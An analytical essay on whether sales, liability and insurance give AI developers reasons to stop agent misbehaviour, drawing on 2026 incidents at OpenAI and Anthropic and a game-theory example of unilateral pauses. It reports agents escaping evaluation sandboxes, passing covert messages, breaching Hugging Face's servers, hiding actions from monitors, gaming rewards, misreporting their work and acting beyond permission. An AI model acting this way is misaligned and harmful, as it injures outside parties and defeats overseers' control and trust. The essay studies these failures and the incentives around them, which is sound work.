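A year later, OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had not bought them. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

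OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and then found a way to reach the internet through it. In July, agents running an unreleased research model did both again. They found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, combined these with previously unknown software flaws, and took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained more credentials and a limited amount of private data. They were looking for help with ExploitGym, the test they were taking. Its 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages.

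Most of these agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because the published version of the test also checks whether the solver used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Staff had fixed the part of the problem that interrupted their own work, and the evaluations started again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the May and July incidents as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the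 intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led the company to its own agents.

OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the break-in, but it didn't apply them to the evaluations. In later tests, it found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The automated check that OpenAI sells with Codex would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was also monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, and by its own estimate the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had a technical reason to remove some safeguards, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring. OpenAI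 had stronger protections where customers used its agents than elsewhere, which is what one would expect if customers were the main source of pressure.

### What the response cost OpenAI

OpenAI isolated the research model, moved staff to security and alignment work, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller runs in September. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

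OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had played no part in the break-in but was also late, partly for another reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI's tests could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and that the company had expanded its testing. The release began on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

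Precautions against misbehaviour also inconvenience customers. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring that can stop an agent when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, but for API customers the task stops. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat worse performance on long unsupervised work to lower the risk, at least until it can reduce the false alarms.

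Concern about sales is unlikely to have prompted any of this directly, because the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. The risk of losing staff may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Those departures may have had other causes, and Freedman is an outsider, but a developer that depends on a small number of researchers has to take their objections seriously even when its customers are content.

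### The second pause

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its agents had searched federal websites and gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

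The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, although the timing suggests a response to public embarrassment. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have started around 20 September, about five days before OpenAI disclosed the government incidents. If so, the company first acted on a problem it had found itself, and only the announcement coincided with the bad news. Both reports rely on OpenAI's account.

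During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services. The pause allowed real repairs, but the results also show how much the first round of hardening had missed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research added that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the publicly known incidents were a small part of the total.

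### Anthropic's halted tests and reassigned engineers

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of its own tests. In all these cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the victims were again outsiders.

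Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both kinds of testing and most of the training had restarted by the end of August, with a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Some training environments still needed a manual review.

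The more expensive measures came before the July incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. In April, it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments during the freeze. That same month, its security team began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer, before those incidents.

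Halting new features in a fast-growing market means giving up sales, so it is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in testing. However, Anthropic was partly protecting its own property, because it feared that well-resourced attackers would steal its models. The effort mostly did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where a failure would mainly hurt others. OpenAI had also left its evaluations unmonitored.

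Anthropic thinks its work to fix flawed training environments prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but it can't measure how much of the danger the fixes removed. Anthropic also admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms.

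### The model that OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of a developer withholding a product over hidden misbehaviour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. It wrote better than earlier models and handled long tasks better without human help, but in internal tests it misreported its actions more often than its predecessor, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. It sometimes began work without the user's permission, or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists honesty among the tests it failed.

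Customers had never used the agent, so they had not complained about it, and many would probably have liked it. OpenAI may have expected complaints later, or feared another scandal so soon after the summer. Whatever its motive, it refused to sell a more capable agent because of a fault that buyers would often have missed. People who doubt that markets correct misbehaviour would not have predicted that.

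OpenAI plans to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series, so it lost some time and training but not the whole investment. OpenAI had measured an improvement in honest reporting in GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's successor got worse again. Misbehaviour can therefore rise from one trained model to the next while customers see no increase, as long as the developer tests for it and holds back the models that fail.

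| Case | Who was harmed | What prompted the response | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A user | His public complaint | Engineering time |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Another company | A security alert, after the victim's disclosure | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | An internal discovery, by OpenAI's account | 11 days of training its most capable models |
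| Anthropic, April 2026 | Nobody | Its security team's forecast | Work by about 150 engineers, and most new features |
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Outside organisations | A check prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Several weeks of riskier training, and some tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Nobody | Internal tests | A planned release |

### The price of slowing alone

These sacrifices were short. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 6% in 11 days, so a developer that pauses for that long falls only slightly behind. A six-month pause would put it much further behind, and both leading developers have indicated that they don't want to attempt anything like that alone.

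In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced a pause days later. Both companies were preparing to go public.

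By September, the heads of both companies were calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic had argued in August that it could put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race to the bottom required companies and governments to coordinate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as confirming that it will not slow down alone. He adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

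An invented example shows why a developer might want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause first. Suppose two developers would each lose $0.5 billion in delayed sales by pausing. If only one pauses, it also loses $2 billion of business to the other. Each pause lowers the chance of a scandal by five percentage points. The scandal would cost each developer $20 billion, so each pause is worth $1 billion to both the developer that pauses and the other one. The table gives the first developer's gain or loss.

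| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The first developer pauses** | Gains $1.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| **The first developer continues** | Gains $3 billion | No change |

Continuing pays better for each company whatever its rival does, so neither pauses, although both would be $1.5 billion better off if they paused together. It is realistic to assume that a scandal would hurt both companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and Anthropic's own business.

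OpenAI did pause alone twice, so the penalty for a short pause must be smaller than in this example, or the benefit to the developer larger. The calls for coordination are also weaker evidence than they look. A leading developer could benefit from rules that hold back the companies behind it, and it loses nothing by calling for caution if nobody acts on the call. The US government showed little interest. Donald Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

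Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took the company's August pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means developers taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard and doesn't require a fixed delay. Freedman thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are aligned.

### Whether customers left

Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus allows a comparison of revenue before and after the July incidents. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. For the third quarter, thezvi cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, which does not come from the filing. Half-year accounts in a prospectus are usually unaudited.

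| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | About 145% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | About 45% |

Customers as a group did not leave. Growth slowed sharply in the quarter when the incidents became public, but thezvi blames users' dislike of several new models, the Anthropic rules on keeping customer data that put some people off one of them, and possibly a seasonal summer slowdown. He also thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the more notorious attack. If customers had been punishing developers for misbehaviour, OpenAI should have suffered more.

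Nobody has published a credible estimate of what the incidents cost Anthropic, which depends on how fast its revenue would have grown without them. If revenue would have risen by 60%, the third quarter would have brought in about $18.5 billion and the incidents could have cost up to $1.7 billion, but they cost nothing if it would have risen by 45% anyway.

Two other figures in the prospectus seem to show loyalty, but neither shows how many customers left. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each over the previous 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A customer that spent this much by July and left in August would still be in the September count. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains the other figure, a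 net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that a group of customers that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, even counting those who left. The rate would be the same if three customers out of ten had left and the other seven each spent almost 13 times as much as before.

Growth is also weak evidence of customer indifference for other reasons. The victims in July were not customers, so a customer could deplore the incidents and still have no complaint about the product. Axios noted in August that every major developer had reported some kind of hacking incident, so customers had no obviously safer supplier to switch to. Customers can also keep buying while they restrict what an agent may do, turn on an automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode, or abandon their riskier projects, as some firms in EMA's survey did with their pilots. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends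 on how much customers use its models, so an agent that has to repeat a badly done job can increase revenue, at least until the customer loses patience.

A few large customers could apply more pressure than thousands of small ones. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If both revenue figures are accurate, that is about $8 billion, or more than $1.6 billion each on average. Any of them could privately demand better testing or compensation, and outsiders couldn't tell from total revenue.

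Economists can sometimes estimate what investors think an incident will cost by comparing a company's return in the days after the news with what they would expect from the rest of the market. This doesn't work for OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2026, because the public could not yet trade their shares. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). That followed the disclosure of financial details and came during a worldwide fall in technology stocks, so it isn't clear evidence of how investors respond to misbehaviour. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the next incident will provide a better test.

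### Who pays in law and by contract

When a human agent exceeds his authority, the law can make him pay for the loss. Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example in *AI Agents and the Law*: an agent who is authorized to spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may owe the extra $50. Software cannot pay, so the loss has to fall on the user, the deployer, the developer or the other party to the transaction.

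The best-known ruling placed liability on the deployer. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The sum was under C$1,000, and the tribunal's small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, so it did not settle who pays when an agent does something that neither the deployer nor the user wanted.

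A deployer that pays such a claim may not recover much from the developer. In 2025 the standard commercial terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a small company pays $200 a month for a coding agent that destroys a database worth $50,000. Under such a limit, the company could recover at most $2,400, about 5% of its loss, and only if it proved that the developer was liable. Large customers can negotiate different terms. Tsoy's finding that moving liability between the two sides has no effect on safety holds only if customers know the risk when they agree to the price, and a small company buying a standard subscription probably doesn't.

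A limit in a contract generally doesn't bind people who never signed it, so an outside victim could sue for the full loss. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic has warned investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that its contracts might not protect it. Companies have a reason to list every conceivable danger before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Even so, a company that expects lawsuits over its agents' actions has a financial reason to prevent misbehaviour, whether or not its customers care about it.

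Victims who don't know they have lost anything will not sue. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose user asks for a price below $500. The agent finds the item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. But the user is satisfied, and the company that could correct the agent earns money from the more expensive purchase.

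### What insurance could add

An insurer could put a price on misbehaviour that buyers find hard to see. Its premium is roughly

(1 + k) × n × f × L,

where n is the number of tasks a year, f is the chance that a task leads to an insured loss, L is the average loss and k covers the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year, f is 0.01%, L is $20,000 and k is 0.3. The premium is $26,000. If another agent halves f, the premium falls to $13,000, and the company should be willing to pay up to $13,000 a year more for that agent, even if it never examines the agent itself. With 1,000 such customers, the developer of the safer agent could earn an extra $13 million a year. The insurer can also afford inspections that no single customer would pay for, because it spreads their cost over all its policies.

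This works only if the insurer can estimate f. The company in the example should expect one loss a year with the worse agent and half a loss with the better one. Its chance of a year without losses is 37% with the worse agent and 61% with the better one, so the insurer can learn little from one customer's record about which is safer. To be fairly sure, it would need records of around 400,000 tasks from each agent, with about 40 losses from the worse one and 20 from the better one. Only about ten weeks passed between METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and the release of the model's successor. To collect 400,000 tasks in that time, the insurer would need about 200 customers of this size using the same model, all reporting their losses promptly. It could base premiums on the developer's tests instead, but then a developer might train its agents to do well on those tests.

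Losses may also happen at the same time. If 1,000 insured companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same model, and a single fault has a 1% chance of hitting all of them, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

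Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI, including agents. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, which gives the deployer a stronger reason to be careful if it knows about the exclusion and has enough assets to cover the loss.

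Others have written policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well a tool works, and the policy can pay if performance later falls well below that level, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded by a former Anthropic employee, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Insurers can use such audits to reward good safeguards before they have enough claims to base premiums on.

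Even a well-priced policy covers only losses that somebody discovers and claims, so the false report about the 80 files might never lead to a claim. Premiums based on claims would then have the same weakness as sales as an incentive, because they would reward only a reduction in visible losses. An insurer could correct for this by inspecting random samples of finished work, but inspections would cost more for longer tasks.
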